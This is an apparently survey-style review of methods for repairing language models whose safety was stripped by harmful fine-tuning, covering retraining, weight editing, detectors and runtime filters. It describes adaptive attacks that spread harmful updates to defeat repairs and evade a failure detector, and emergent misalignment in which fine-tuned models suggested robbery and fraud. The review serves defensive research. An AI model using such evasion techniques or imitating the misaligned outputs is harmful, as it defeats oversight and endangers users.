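The choice of repair data mattered about as much as the choice of method. Zhang and colleagues drew 950 preference pairs from one public dataset, safe-rlhf, and 500 from another, hh-rlhf. The hh-rlhf pairs worked much worse. When ORPO was used for both the attack and the repair, they lowered Llama's share of unsafe answers only from 74% to 63%. The original rate was 35%, so the recovery fraction was about 0.28. Repair with hh-rlhf could also reduce utility. One LoRA repair cut Llama's average utility score from 77.5 to 55.8. Zhang and colleagues attribute the loss to weaker instruction-following, since some benchmarks count an answer as wrong if it is in the wrong format.

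### Why the two studies disagree

The two studies report very different ASRs for the two models they share, even before any harmful fine-tuning. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, *Safety at One Shot* reports 1.5%, whereas Zhang and colleagues report 35.1%. For the same version of Mistral 7B, the figures are 23.6% and 53.1%. Because the models are the same, the differences must come from the tests.

Zhang and colleagues used 1,900 questions, 255 of which ask for legal, financial or health advice. A model may answer many of these and still seem aligned. Zhang and colleagues also used three judge models, while *Safety at One Shot* used one classifier to measure attack success rate (ASR).

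The repair data differ even more. The single example is an explicit refusal. Zhang and colleagues point out that in public preference datasets, the preferred answer only has to be more benign than the rejected one, and it may discuss the subject at length. Training on such answers does not necessarily teach a model to refuse. It could even make a very cautious model like Gemma less cautious, which would explain some of the repairs that backfired.

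An experiment by Zhang and colleagues supports this explanation. When they reused the attack data with the preferences swapped, so that explicit refusals became the preferred answers, ORPO repaired Llama better than it did with either public dataset. But the swapped data also covered the same questions as the attack, so the experiment does not show how much of the improvement came from the refusals and how much from the matching questions. A company vetting a third-party model would rarely have the attack questions, but it can easily write refusals.

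The same difference may explain why DPO did so well in Zhang and colleagues' repairs. They suggest that supervised training and ORPO imitate the wording of varied safe answers too closely, whereas DPO learns what separates better answers from worse ones. If so, DPO's advantage could shrink or disappear when the repair data are plain refusals. Neither study compares the methods on plain refusals after the same attacks.

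The attacks also differ. *Safety at One Shot* mostly used 100 harmful examples, which produced an ASR above 95% on all three models in its main table. Zhang and colleagues used 390 examples but often did less damage, especially to Gemma. Repairs look more impressive after severe damage because there is more to undo.

Disagreements like this are common in research on repair. *SafeTune* (Seth, Sadhu and colleagues, 2026) counts more than thirty methods for preventing or repairing such damage, and notes that researchers typically test a new method on their own damaged model, with their own judge and baselines. Its software library is meant to let people compare methods on the same models with the same tests. Until someone compares the single-example repair and DPO this way, nobody can say which is better.

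### Refusing direct requests is an easy test

Both studies test repaired models with direct requests. Prefilling is a harder test, in which the tester writes the opening words of a harmful answer and the model continues from there. An aligned model should stop and refuse, but many do not, because their safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of a response.

*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) used both tests on models made less safe by harmless fine-tuning. Its repair method also trains on harmful requests, but it penalizes tokens that had a high probability before the model's safety training and have a lower one now. On direct requests, the repair reduced harmful responses to 1.0% or less in three models. Under prefilling, the repaired model still failed 44.5% of the time.

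The repaired model failed no more often than the original model, which failed 47.4% of the time, so in this sense the repair was complete. Other methods did not do as well. SaLoRA, which tries to preserve safety during fine-tuning, kept harmful responses to direct requests at 8.1% or lower in all three models, but its failure rate under prefilling was 69.3%. Testing only direct requests would have missed most of that damage. Similarly, an ASR of 0.0% after training on one refusal doesn't show whether the model would still fail under prefilling. This matters most where users can control how a response begins, as anyone running an open-weight model can.

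### Repairing emergent misalignment

Harmful fine-tuning can also affect behavior that has little to do with refusing requests. In emergent misalignment, training on a narrow set of bad material, such as code with hidden security flaws, makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. In the OpenAI study *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on incorrect advice about car maintenance. When asked for ways to make money quickly, the model gave suggestions that included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

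The same study found that this behaviour was easy to reverse. The researchers trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code, then trained it on correct answers and scored it on 44 questions that might bring out malicious behaviour. After 35 training steps on secure code, 0.1% of its answers were misaligned, a single ambiguous case. Correct health advice worked nearly as well, leaving 0.5% misaligned, though it was unrelated to code or to refusing harmful requests.

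The paper gives the number of examples this took as 120 in one place and 200 in another, and 35 steps of four examples would make 140. All three figures are a small fraction of the 6,000 examples that caused the damage.

The repair was less complete than the main score suggests. On a broader set of questions, every kind of misaligned behaviour became rarer, but some were still above their original levels after 180 steps. The model trained on health advice also remained more likely to write insecure code than the one trained on secure code. Unrelated good data seem to suppress the broad misbehaviour but leave more of the narrow habit that caused it. A defender who doesn't know what the attacker trained on could easily miss that habit. Wang and colleagues warn that their result applies to this type of misalignment and does not show that light fine-tuning can repair every kind.

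### Response length as a shortcut

A repair that appears instant can have a simple cause in the data. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) studied emergent misalignment in Qwen2.5-14B, an open-weight model. They used 6,000 personal finance questions, each with a risky answer and a safe one, and trained the model on the risky answers, then the safe ones, then the risky ones again. At regular intervals they asked it eight harmless questions, 50 times each, and had another model judge the answers.

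The first round of risky advice misaligned the model. The safe advice then appeared to repair it within 40 examples, and a second round of risky advice failed to misalign it again. The researchers then noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, so they shortened the safe answers to match and repeated the experiment. This time, the second round misaligned the repaired model.

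The effect on the speed of repair is less certain. According to the paper's summary, rapid realignment largely disappears once the lengths match, but the caption to the figure with the matched results still describes quick realignment. The safest reading is that length explained the apparent durability and an unknown part of the speed. The evidence comes from a single model and mainly one dataset, although the researchers report similar trends with medical advice.

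Differences in answer length can mislead because training reinforces anything that makes the target answers more probable. If every safe answer is long, a model can reduce its loss partly by learning to write long answers, and a judge may then rate it as better aligned. The next round of training might not reverse this change in style as it would a change in the model's judgement.

### What this means for repair with one example

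A single training example gives a model no information about which of the example's features matter. The refusal in *Safety at One Shot* is short, begins with an apology and ends by pointing to security guidelines, and the model could learn any of these features. The paper shows a repaired Llama model answering a request about bombs with a brief apology that ends with "Please follow safety guidelines", almost the wording of the training example. The original Llama had refused the same request at greater length, explaining that making such a device is illegal and dangerous.

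When the researchers chose their example from a different public dataset, the search selected a vague request for "something bad", paired with a reply that the model did not understand the question. That reply is hardly a safety refusal, yet training on this example reduced the ASR of the attacked Llama models to 0.0%. Perhaps a short answer that avoids the request is enough to trigger refusals the model learned in earlier training.

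But length alone cannot explain the results. The repaired models still wrote full solutions to mathematics problems and useful database queries, so they had not simply learned to be brief. Refusals of the same length also did not work equally well. The paper's sample refusals for illegal activity and malware are both 13 words long, but training on examples from those categories left ASRs of 0.6% and 16.4%. The findings about emergent misalignment may not carry over directly either. Rao and colleagues saw no strong effect on a standard test of harmful requests, so their model had probably kept most of its refusals, whereas the attacks in *Safety at One Shot* removed them.

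To help determine whether one example restores a model's safety or only its habit of refusing, researchers could train three copies of the same attacked model, one on a single short refusal, one on a single long refusal and one on a single short answer to a harmless question. They could then test each copy with direct requests, prefilled responses and harmless requests that sound dangerous. If the harmless answer reduced the attack success rate nearly as much as the refusals did, most of the effect would come from the form of the example. If only the refusals worked, and they also worked under prefilling, there would be much better reason to believe that one example can restore safety.

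## Repair without retraining

A defender can also repair an attacked model by editing its weights with a formula, without training it on safe examples. Most of these methods work on the update, which is the difference between the attacked weights and the original ones:

ΔW = W_attacked − W_original

Every weight matrix in the model has its own ΔW. If the attack taught the model nothing useful, a defender who has the original model can go back to it. Editing is worthwhile when the update also contains something the owner wants to keep, such as a customer's task, or when the defender does not have the original. The defender then has to separate the harmful part of the weights from the useful part. Most of the methods fall into two of the four families that *SLDR* (October 2026) describes: restoring selected parts of the weights, and rolling back or pruning them.

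### Projecting the update onto a safe subspace

Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, proposed one of the early methods. They assumed that the difference between a developer's aligned chat model and its unaligned base model shows which directions in the weights are safe. For each layer, the defender calculates

V = W_aligned − W_base

C = V Vᵀ ÷ ‖V‖

where ‖V‖ is the overall size of the matrix (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). Multiplying ΔW by C favours the parts of the update that lie in the directions in which alignment changed the model. The defender then checks how far this turns the update away from its old direction:

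similarity = ⟨ΔW, CΔW⟩ ÷ (‖ΔW‖ × ‖CΔW‖)

The brackets ⟨ ⟩ mean multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The similarity is 1 when the two matrices point in the same direction. The defender replaces ΔW with CΔW only in layers where the similarity is below a threshold τ. The calculation needs no data or training, only the base and aligned weights, and many developers of open-weight models publish both.

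In the main test, 100 harmful examples raised the ASR of Llama-2-7B-Chat from 3.0% to 95.8%, and Safe LoRA brought it back to 3.0%. The model's score for conversation quality also returned to its original level. But the researchers projected every layer in this test, and discarding the update would have achieved the same result. In a more informative second test, they mixed the 100 harmful examples with 1,000 dialogue summarization examples, then projected only seven layers. The ASR fell from 45.5% to 8.8%, while the summary score fell only from 50.7 to 49.8, still far above the original model's 34.

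The result depends heavily on the threshold. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* tested a similar projection on Llama-3.1-8B after an attack with 100 harmful examples. The repaired model refused at most 4% of harmful requests at a threshold of 0.5, 52% to 80% at 0.7, and 88% to 96% at 1.0, which projects every layer. *SafeMERGE* (2025) also tuned the threshold between 0.1 and 1.0. A defender can only choose a threshold by measuring its effects, so in practice the method does need test data.

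Much of the repair comes from projection making the update smaller, though the choice of direction clearly adds something. At a threshold of 1.0, projection left only 8% to 17% of the update's size. When the researchers shrank each update by the same amount without changing its direction, the model refused 48% to 78% of harmful requests. An update that small may retain little of what the model learned for the customer's task.

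### Pruning weights tied to harmful output

Antidote does not require the original model. Huang, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2024), in *Antidote*, used harmful requests with harmful answers to find the weights that matter most for producing harmful text, then set those weights to zero. The importance of weight j is

importance(j) = average over the harmful examples of |wⱼ| × ‖Xⱼ‖

where Xⱼ is the signal that enters the weight. A large weight with a strong input therefore scores highly. The defender selects the top share α of the weights and records them in a mask m, which contains a 1 for each selected weight and a 0 for every other. The repaired weights are

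W_repaired = (1 − m) ⊙ W_attacked

where ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. The whole step took about two and a half minutes on one graphics processor.

Antidote reduced the attack success rate (ASR) only modestly. The researchers fine-tuned a Llama 2 model on a sentiment task in which 20% of the examples were harmful, which left it with an ASR of 79.4%. Pruning a tenth of the weights lowered the ASR to 64.6% and reduced task accuracy by about two points. The same fine-tuning without harmful examples gave an ASR of 52.3%, so this pruning removed only about half of the increase caused by the harmful examples. Pruning a quarter of the weights lowered the ASR further, to 57.0%, but task accuracy fell from 95% to 80%.

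It is also doubtful that the pruned weights are specifically harmful. When the researchers chose the weights using harmless data, the average ASR was 68.5%, compared with 67.4% with harmful data. Most of the benefit seems to come from removing weights that matter for text of any kind.

### Adding an optimised perturbation

In *Panacea*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) first added random noise to an attacked model's weights, which made it give fewer harmful answers. The noise also reduced the model's performance on the task it had learned, and at the highest noise level the model solved only 0.7% of mathematics problems. The researchers therefore looked for a change that would disrupt harmful answers more than useful ones.

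Let h(w) be the model's loss on a set of harmful examples, which is high when the model is bad at producing harmful answers. Among all small changes of size ρ, the one that raises this loss fastest follows its gradient:

ε = ρ × ∇h(w) ÷ ‖∇h(w)‖

Panacea recalculates ε at every step of the customer's fine-tuning. Each step also moves the weights towards a point where adding ε will raise the harmful loss as much as possible:

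w_next = w + η [ λ(∇h(w + ε) − ∇h(w)) − ∇g(w) ]

Here g is the loss on the customer's data, η is the learning rate and λ controls the strength of the safety term. After the last step, the provider adds ε to the weights.

As published, the method requires a set of harmful examples (1,000 in the experiments) and control of the fine-tuning run. It therefore suits a provider of fine-tuning services rather than a company that downloads a finished model.

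However, the training part of Panacea may not be essential. For a Llama 2 model fine-tuned on mathematics data with 10% harmful examples, Panacea reduced the attack success rate (ASR) from 45.8% to 20.1% without lowering accuracy. When the researchers left out the final perturbation, the ASR was 44.3%, so the perturbation accounted for almost all of the reduction. Making λ ten times smaller raised the ASR only to 22.5%, while making it ten times larger lowered the ASR to 5.3% but roughly halved the accuracy. A company with only the finished weights and some harmful examples might therefore do nearly as well by calculating the perturbation afterwards.

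### Transplanting weights from a safer model

In 2025, Yi, Zheng and colleagues, in *NLSR*, tried replacing damaged parts of a model with parts from a safer one. They first built a reference model meant to be safer than the original. This requires two aligned versions of the model, a weaker one (W₀) from supervised training and a stronger one (Wₐ) from preference training. The reference continues the line from the weaker version through the stronger one:

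W_ref = (1 + β)Wₐ − βW₀

For example, if a weight is 0.10 in the weaker version and 0.14 in the stronger one, and β is 0.5, the reference weight is 0.16.

The method next finds the weights that matter most for safe answers. It runs safety examples through the reference model and looks for a lower-rank version of each layer that gives nearly the same output. It then selects the 20% of entries that are largest in that version. The paper calls these "neurons", although they are individual entries in the LoRA matrices.

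The method then compares these entries in the attacked and reference models, using the same kind of similarity as Safe LoRA. Layers that differ more are more likely to receive a transplant. If B and A are the two thin matrices of a LoRA update, the repaired update in such a layer is

(M_B ⊙ B_ref)(M_A ⊙ A_ref) + ((1 − M_B) ⊙ B_attacked)((1 − M_A) ⊙ A_attacked)

where the masks M_B and M_A contain a 1 for each safety-related entry. The first product comes from the reference model and the second keeps the rest of the attacked one.

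When 1% to 30% of the examples in a sentiment task were harmful, the repair lowered the average ASR from 61.1% to 22.8%, and task accuracy stayed at about 95%. But the repair depends on the quality of the alignment it copies. When the original model had received only supervised safety training, the ASR fell only from 53.3% to 46.6%. The method also needs two aligned versions of the model, so it suits a developer or provider that aligned the model itself better than a company that downloaded it.

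### Repair during compression

Companies often compress a model before deploying it by storing its numbers with fewer bits, which is called quantization. *Q-realign* (Tan, Song and colleagues, 2026) also uses this step to repair the model. It tunes the quantization settings, such as how to scale the numbers and where to cut off extreme values, without training the underlying weights.

It first trains a simple linear classifier on each layer of the original aligned model to tell harmful requests from harmless ones by the model's internal activity. These classifiers then guide the compression of the attacked model. For a harmless request, the loss is

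‖Wh − Ŵĥ‖²

where W and h are a layer's weights and incoming activity before compression, and Ŵ and ĥ are the same after it. This keeps the layer's output close to what it was. For a harmful request, the loss is instead

λ log(1 + exp(−(aᵀĥ + b)))

where a and b come from the classifier. Reducing this loss moves the activity further onto the side of the boundary where the original model had harmful requests.

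The defender needs the original model and some requests of both kinds, but no written refusals. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the average attack success rate fell from 37.3% to 7.6%, and accuracy fell by less than one point. Repairing a model of this size took under 40 minutes on one consumer graphics card.

Several of these papers also test rival methods, so the results a method's developers report can be compared with those from other researchers. The percentages are ASRs before and after repair. All are averages over several models or attack doses, except the Safe LoRA paper's results for its own method.

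| Method | What the defender needs besides the attacked weights | In its own paper | In other papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe LoRA | Base and aligned weights | 95.8% → 3.0% | 43.5% → 44.5% (Panacea); 61.1% → 53.1% (NLSR); 37.3% → 30.5% (Q-realign) |
| Antidote | Harmful requests with harmful answers | 73.5% → 60.9% | 43.5% → 30.5% (Panacea) |
| Panacea | Harmful requests with harmful answers; control of the fine-tuning | 43.5% → 23.7% | 37.3% → 22.4% (Q-realign) |
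| NLSR | Two aligned versions; safety examples | 61.1% → 22.8% | – |
| Q-realign | Original weights; harmful and harmless requests | 37.3% → 7.6% | – |

Safe LoRA does far worse in other people's tests than in its own paper, and the threshold is a likely reason. Yi and colleagues, for instance, set it at 0.6. The tests of a similar projection on Llama-3.1-8B did not include 0.6, but the projection restored almost no refusals at 0.5 and only some at 0.7. Antidote and Panacea do about as well in other papers as in their own. The table has only the developers' results for NLSR and Q-realign, so there is reason to be more cautious about them.

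### A worked example of removing the largest directions

Another approach is to remove the strongest patterns in the update. Singular value decomposition, the technique that *Safety at One Shot* applied to gradients, writes any matrix as a sum of simple patterns:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each u and v is a vector of length 1, and σ is the pattern's singular value, or strength. Removing the top k directions means leaving out the k strongest patterns and adding the rest to the original weights.

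Suppose an attack changed a three-by-three weight matrix. The table shows invented changes, in thousandths, and the three patterns that add up to them. A pattern's energy is its singular value squared.

| Part of the update | Singular value | Row 1 | Row 2 | Row 3 | Share of energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole update | – | 16, 8, 2 | 8, 22, 10 | 2, 10, 25 | 100% |
| First pattern | 36 | 4, 8, 8 | 8, 16, 16 | 8, 16, 16 | 76% |
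| Second pattern | 18 | 8, 4, −8 | 4, 2, −4 | −8, −4, 8 | 19% |
| Third pattern | 9 | 4, −4, 2 | −4, 4, −2 | 2, −2, 1 | 5% |

Removing the top two directions leaves only the third pattern. The bottom-right weight, which the attack had raised by 25 thousandths, is now 1 thousandth above its original value. The repair has removed 95% of the energy, and if the harm was in the two strong patterns, the repair has removed that too.

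This works only because the update is concentrated. If all three patterns had been equally strong, removing two would have left a third of the energy. Real matrices have thousands of rows and columns, but a rank-16 LoRA update has at most 16 patterns.

### How well removing two directions works

*Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, from October 2026, tests this repair most thoroughly. The defender has the original and attacked weights but not the attack data. The researchers attacked four models by training them on 5 to 100 harmful examples for three epochs, using LoRA on only the attention matrices (the part of each layer that relates words to one another). They then removed the top two directions from every update and counted how often the models refused harmful requests fluently and explicitly.

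| Model | Top one removed | Top two removed | Top four removed | Two random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4–98% | 76–100% | 94–98% | 0–14% |
| Tulu-3-8B-DPO | 94–100% | 100% | 100% | 0–6% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 98–100% | 100% | 100% | 0–26% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 88–100% | 100% | 100% | 0–26% |

The percentages are the share of harmful requests refused across all runs in which the attack had worked. Removing random directions did little, but it also removed less energy, so the comparison does not prove that the top two directions are special.

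The repair did not cause over-refusal. In 12 of the runs, the repaired models refused 0.8% of harmless requests that sound dangerous, compared with 3.5% for the original models. Recovery was a little weaker on HarmBench, a second set of harmful requests, where the original models refused 88% and the repaired models refused 81%.

It is less clear how much of a customer's fine-tuning gains survive the repair. The researchers also attacked Llama with mixtures of harmful and ordinary examples, then removed only as many directions as needed to restore refusal. The repaired model kept 98% of its gain from the ordinary examples when measured by the probability the model assigned to good reference answers, but only 28% when measured by how closely its own answers matched the references. The second figure is probably closer to customers' experience, because they see the model's answers.

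### Ordinary changes and adaptive attacks

On Llama-3.1-8B, the repair became much weaker when the researchers changed ordinary training settings in the attack. When the attack trained only the four attention matrices for three epochs, the repaired model refused 99% as often as the original model. This fell to 74% when the attack trained all seven types of weight matrix, and to 35% when it also ran for eight epochs. An attacker could easily make either change without knowing anything about the repair.

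With longer training, the update became more concentrated. Its top two directions held 50% of its energy after one epoch and about 60% after eight. But the whole update also more than tripled in size, so the repair left a larger remainder. By a rough calculation from the paper's averages, that remainder was about three times as large after eight epochs as after one.

The adaptive attack spread the harmful change over many directions so that removing two would not undo it. Only 15% of the update's energy was in the top two, and removing them had no effect. The repaired model refused none of the harmful requests, and a separate safety classifier classified 94% to 98% of its answers as unsafe. A second adaptive attack failed, because it removed the model's refusals in only two of three runs, and in those two the repair brought the refusal rate back to between 72% and 94%.

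However, the successful attack was adapted only to this repair. Projecting the update, as Safe LoRA does, restored refusal to between 94% and 98%, and so did shrinking the update to 8% of its size. Projection had no advantage over shrinking here, although it did against ordinary attacks. An attacker who expected shrinking would presumably choose a different attack, so this result does not show that shrinking is a robust repair.

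### Detecting a failed repair

A defender would like to know from the update itself whether removing two directions will be enough. The researchers tried to predict this from how evenly the energy is spread:

participation ratio = (σ₁² + σ₂² + …)² ÷ (σ₁⁴ + σ₂⁴ + …)

In the worked example the ratio is about 1.6, whereas three equally strong patterns would give 3. The detector divides the ratio by the number of available directions, so its score approaches 1 when the update is spread evenly across them. The researchers used 75 harmless fine-tunes of Llama to set the alarm level so that the detector flags at most 5% of them.

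They then ran the detector on 27 attacks. The repair failed after 14 of these, leaving refusal below 80% of its original level, and the detector flagged only 3 of the 14. All three were the adaptive attack that spread its update, which scored about 0.97, while no harmless fine-tune scored above 0.55. The detector missed ten ordinary attacks and one adaptive attack, which scored between 0.30 and 0.37, well within the harmless range. A low score is therefore no evidence that the repair has worked, so the defender still has to test how the model behaves.

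### Keeping the largest directions instead

*Spectral Unforgetting* (May 2026) recommends almost the opposite repair. Its method, DG-Hard, keeps the strong patterns in an update and removes the weak ones. The reasoning is that fine-tuning makes a few large, structured changes that teach the task and many small, random ones that damage other abilities. For a square matrix, DG-Hard removes every pattern whose singular value is below about 2.86 times the median.

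DG-Hard was tested on models damaged by harmless fine-tuning. Across 14 combinations of model and task, it recovered 81% of the performance lost on unrelated tests and kept 97% of the performance on the task itself. The paper also reports that it restored safety on three measures.

The two papers do not necessarily conflict. The strongest patterns are likely to be the harmful ones after an attack that contains only harmful examples, but are more likely to represent the task after ordinary fine-tuning. A company that doesn't know which kind of training its model received cannot tell whether to remove the strongest or the weakest patterns, and the wrong choice could keep the harmful patterns and remove the useful ones.

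DG-Hard would also do nothing against a typical LoRA attack. A rank-16 update to a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has at most 16 nonzero singular values, so at least 4,080 are zero. The median, and therefore the threshold, is also zero, which leaves nothing to remove except rounding errors.

### Five checks for a proposed defence

*Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* ends with five checks, each prompted by a failure in its experiments. They cover both repairs and layer freezing, a defence that prevents fine-tuning from changing certain layers.

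1. Test the defence against an attacker who knows about it. Refusal fell to zero under adaptive attacks on both layer freezing and the removal of two directions.
2. Report results for a range of attack doses. Layer freezing protected Llama against five harmful examples but not against 100.
3. Test harmless requests. One attempted repair made a model refuse 98% of harmful requests, but it also refused 66% of plainly harmless ones.
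4. Compare the defence with a simpler change of the same size. Shrinking the update worked as well as projecting it against the adaptive attacks.
5. Give the defender something to observe that reveals failure. The detector missed 11 of 14 failed repairs.

The first check would be especially hard for the older methods to pass. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that future attackers might get around Safe LoRA because its workings are public. The fourth check would also help explain why Antidote's results barely depended on whether harmful or harmless data was used to choose which weights to prune.

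### Correcting the model while it runs

A defender can also leave the attacked weights as they are and intercept harmful requests when they arrive. *HyperSafe* (Aliev, Hinojosa and colleagues, 2026) does this with a small side network that has 3% to 4% as many weights as the model. The side network reads the model's internal activity for each request and produces a score between 0 and 1. If the score is above 0.5, the user gets a refusal. Otherwise the fine-tuned model answers as usual.

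HyperSafe builds a separate side network for each model, whereas an ordinary safety filter is the same for every model. It runs about 50 prompts from the model's own task through the model and averages the activity in each layer. A second network, called a hypernetwork, takes these averages and outputs the side network's weights in one pass. Preparing the hypernetwork takes much more work. The researchers fine-tuned each base model on 22 datasets, trained a hypernetwork on 18 of the resulting versions, and tested it on the other four. For training, they paired each of the 18 versions with a side network that had been trained on both harmful and ordinary requests.

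They did this with three different sets of four, which gave 12 unseen tasks for each of two base models. Fine-tuning had raised the average ASR to between 19% and 31%, depending on the model and benchmark, and HyperSafe reduced it below 1% in every case. Average task accuracy fell by less than one point. In the same tests, the single-example repair from *Safety at One Shot* cut Llama's average accuracy from 69.3% to 54.0%. This is a much larger loss than the paper reports.

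Llama's accuracy fell on one task with HyperSafe, from 94.1% to 90.6% in classifying news articles. The fine-tuned model's own answers do not change, so the loss must come from harmless articles that the side network misclassified as harmful requests. More importantly, the tests covered only damage from ordinary fine-tuning. A deliberate attack might change the model's internal activity in ways the hypernetwork has never encountered.

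The side network is separate from the model, so anyone who downloads both can load the model alone and get the attacked version. This takes no training, data or technical skill. Users can just as easily leave out other corrections outside the weights, such as filters or a fixed refusal-style prefix. An edit to the weights is harder to undo, because the user must either attack the model again or find a copy of the attacked version.

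Inference-time correction is therefore useful mainly to fine-tuning providers and to companies that offer a model only through their own service, because their users can send requests but cannot choose which components run. Leaving the weights unchanged also helps these defenders, since they can replace a faulty side network without risking the model's ability to do the task it has learned.

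## Why an attacked model can relearn safe behaviour quickly

Most of the evidence suggests that an attacked model can still tell harmful requests from harmless ones, even though it no longer refuses the harmful ones. A few examples may therefore be enough to make it refuse again, whereas teaching it the distinction from scratch should take many. However, models that have had no safety training can also make this distinction, so its survival cannot fully explain why repair is fast.

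### Reading harmfulness from inside the model

Researchers look for the distinction between harmful and harmless prompts with a linear probe, a simple classifier that computes a weighted sum of the numbers inside a model as it reads a prompt. If the sum is above a threshold, the probe labels the prompt harmful. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* trained probes on six original models, using 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts, and applied them unchanged to the attacked models. This tests whether the information is still there in the same form, whereas a probe trained on an attacked model would show only that the information was somewhere in that model.

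They scored the probes by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AUROC depends only on the order of the prompts' scores. Suppose three harmful prompts score 3, 2 and 1, three harmless ones score −1, −2 and −3, and the probe labels any prompt scoring above 0 as harmful. If an attack lowers every score by 4, the AUROC is still 1, but the probe labels all six prompts harmless.

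In the experiments, the AUROC on Llama-3.1-8B was between 0.892 and 0.997 after attacks with 5 to 100 harmful examples, about the same as in the original model (0.958 to 0.973). Across all six models, it ranged from 0.750 to 0.995 after attacks with 100 examples. But the threshold from before the attack often failed. In 49 of the 72 measurements on the six models, it classified no more than 60% of prompts correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.

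The researchers then reset the probe's threshold using only harmless prompts, which helped in many cases but made some worse. In a stricter test on Llama, with prompts the probe had never seen, this raised average accuracy from 60% to 71%. A better threshold might help a defender build a monitor, but it does not make the model refuse.

### Why the probes prove less than they seem to

In the same test on three base models, which have had no safety training, new probes reached AUROCs of 0.907 to 0.944, compared with 0.946 to 0.976 for the aligned versions. The models therefore learned most of the distinction in pretraining, so its survival after an attack is weak evidence of how much safety training remains. The distinction is also not enough to make a model refuse, since base models have it too.

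A probe may partly detect the wording of prompts rather than their harmfulness. A classifier that used only the words in the prompts reached an AUROC of about 0.84. Probes on the attacked models scored higher in 67 of the 72 measurements, but their margin over this baseline was much smaller than their margin over chance.

*Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) studies 138 versions of eight chat models, all fine-tuned on harmless data. Of these, 84 became at least 10 percentage points more likely to comply with harmful requests. At the last token of the user's request, the original model's probe detected harmfulness as well as before in every version, including one that complied with 92% of harmful requests. But at the last token before the answer, where the chat software marks the start of the model's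 turn, the gap between harmful and harmless prompts shrank to a median of 38% of its original size in the 84 less safe versions, compared with 87% in the others.

One example is a request for instructions on robbing a bank. On a scale where the original model's average harmless prompt is 0 and its average harmful prompt is 1, the request scored 1.02 before fine-tuning, measured just before the answer. After fine-tuning on general instructions, it scored 0.52, and the model began to plan the robbery. After fine-tuning on mathematics problems, it scored 1.01, and the model refused.

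These results fit the routing account of Guo and colleagues, since the model still detects the harm but refuses less. The near-perfect scores at the end of the request are probably too high, because the harmful and harmless prompts came from different collections with different styles. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, word choice alone separated two of these collections with an AUROC of 0.992. When Cao and colleagues used prompts from other sources, the less safe versions kept a median of 84% of the gap at the end of the request and 46% just before the answer. This contrast was smaller than with the original prompts but still present. They also caution that a probe can show that a model contains information without showing that the model uses it.

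### Restoring refusal with the original model's internal states

To find out what a model uses, researchers have to change something inside it and see what happens. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* does this with activation patching. The researchers ran the original and attacked models on the same text. At one layer, they replaced the attacked model's entire internal state with the original's, for the whole prompt and every new token, then let the attacked model's remaining layers finish the computation.

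Refusal returned abruptly once patching reached a certain depth. In the 32-layer Llama model, patching at layer 12 restored refusal on at most 5% of harmful requests, at layer 15 on between 77% and 91%, and at layer 18 on at least 90%. The other models had similar jumps, between about halfway and four-fifths of the way through their layers. Patching in states from harmless prompts restored almost no refusals, so the effect was not just due to disturbing the model.

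The attack had also changed the upper layers, yet they could still produce a refusal when given an internal state from the original model. This is good evidence that much of the refusal mechanism survives. But the inserted state also contains the original model's processing of the request, and at the last layer, patching amounts to copying the original model's answer. The experiment therefore shows how much of the attacked network can stay as it is, but not how easily training could fix the rest.

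Patching also does not identify a fixed place to repair. When the researchers froze layers 0 to 17 and repeated the attack on Llama, refusal still fell to 1% or less, and patching worked at layer 27 or 28 instead of layer 15. Guo and colleagues located the switch between refusal and compliance in the final layer, but they studied harmless fine-tuning and patched only the position where the answer begins. They also converted each layer's state into the words it made most likely. After fine-tuning, the signal for refusal still grew through the later layers, but the signal for compliance appeared earlier and grew stronger.

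*Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* reports that inserting only the strongest single direction of the difference between the two models' states produced at most 39% of the full effect on Llama, but 89% to 100% on OLMo-2-13B. The low-rank gradients behind single-example repair therefore do not imply that every model's refusals depend on one internal direction.

*Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* (2026) reports that pruning neurons linked to reasoning restored safe behaviour in R1, a reasoning model that had become less safe. Pruning adds no new information to a model, so whatever produced the safe answers must already have been in the remaining weights.

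### Elasticity

Another explanation is based on the amount of data in each stage of training. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term elasticity for the tendency of a fine-tuned model to return to the behaviour it learned in pretraining. The paper's theory treats a language model as a text compressor. If the model gives a token a probability of one half, the token takes one bit to encode, and at one eighth it takes three, so a model that predicts a dataset well also compresses it well.

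Now suppose that a model has learned from a large pretraining dataset and a small alignment dataset, and someone adds a little new data. The model gets worse at compressing both older datasets, but not equally. The theory gives the relation

size of dataset × change in the model's distance from it ≈ the same value for both datasets

where distance means KL divergence. If the pretraining dataset is 10,000 times as large as the alignment dataset, the new data moves the model about 10,000 times as far from its alignment data as from its pretraining data. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same pull stretches the weaker spring further.

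The theorem assumes a particular statistical distribution for the data. It also describes a model that fits all three datasets together, whereas developers train on them one after another. The theorem is more useful as an analogy for fine-tuning than for predicting how many examples an attack or repair needs.

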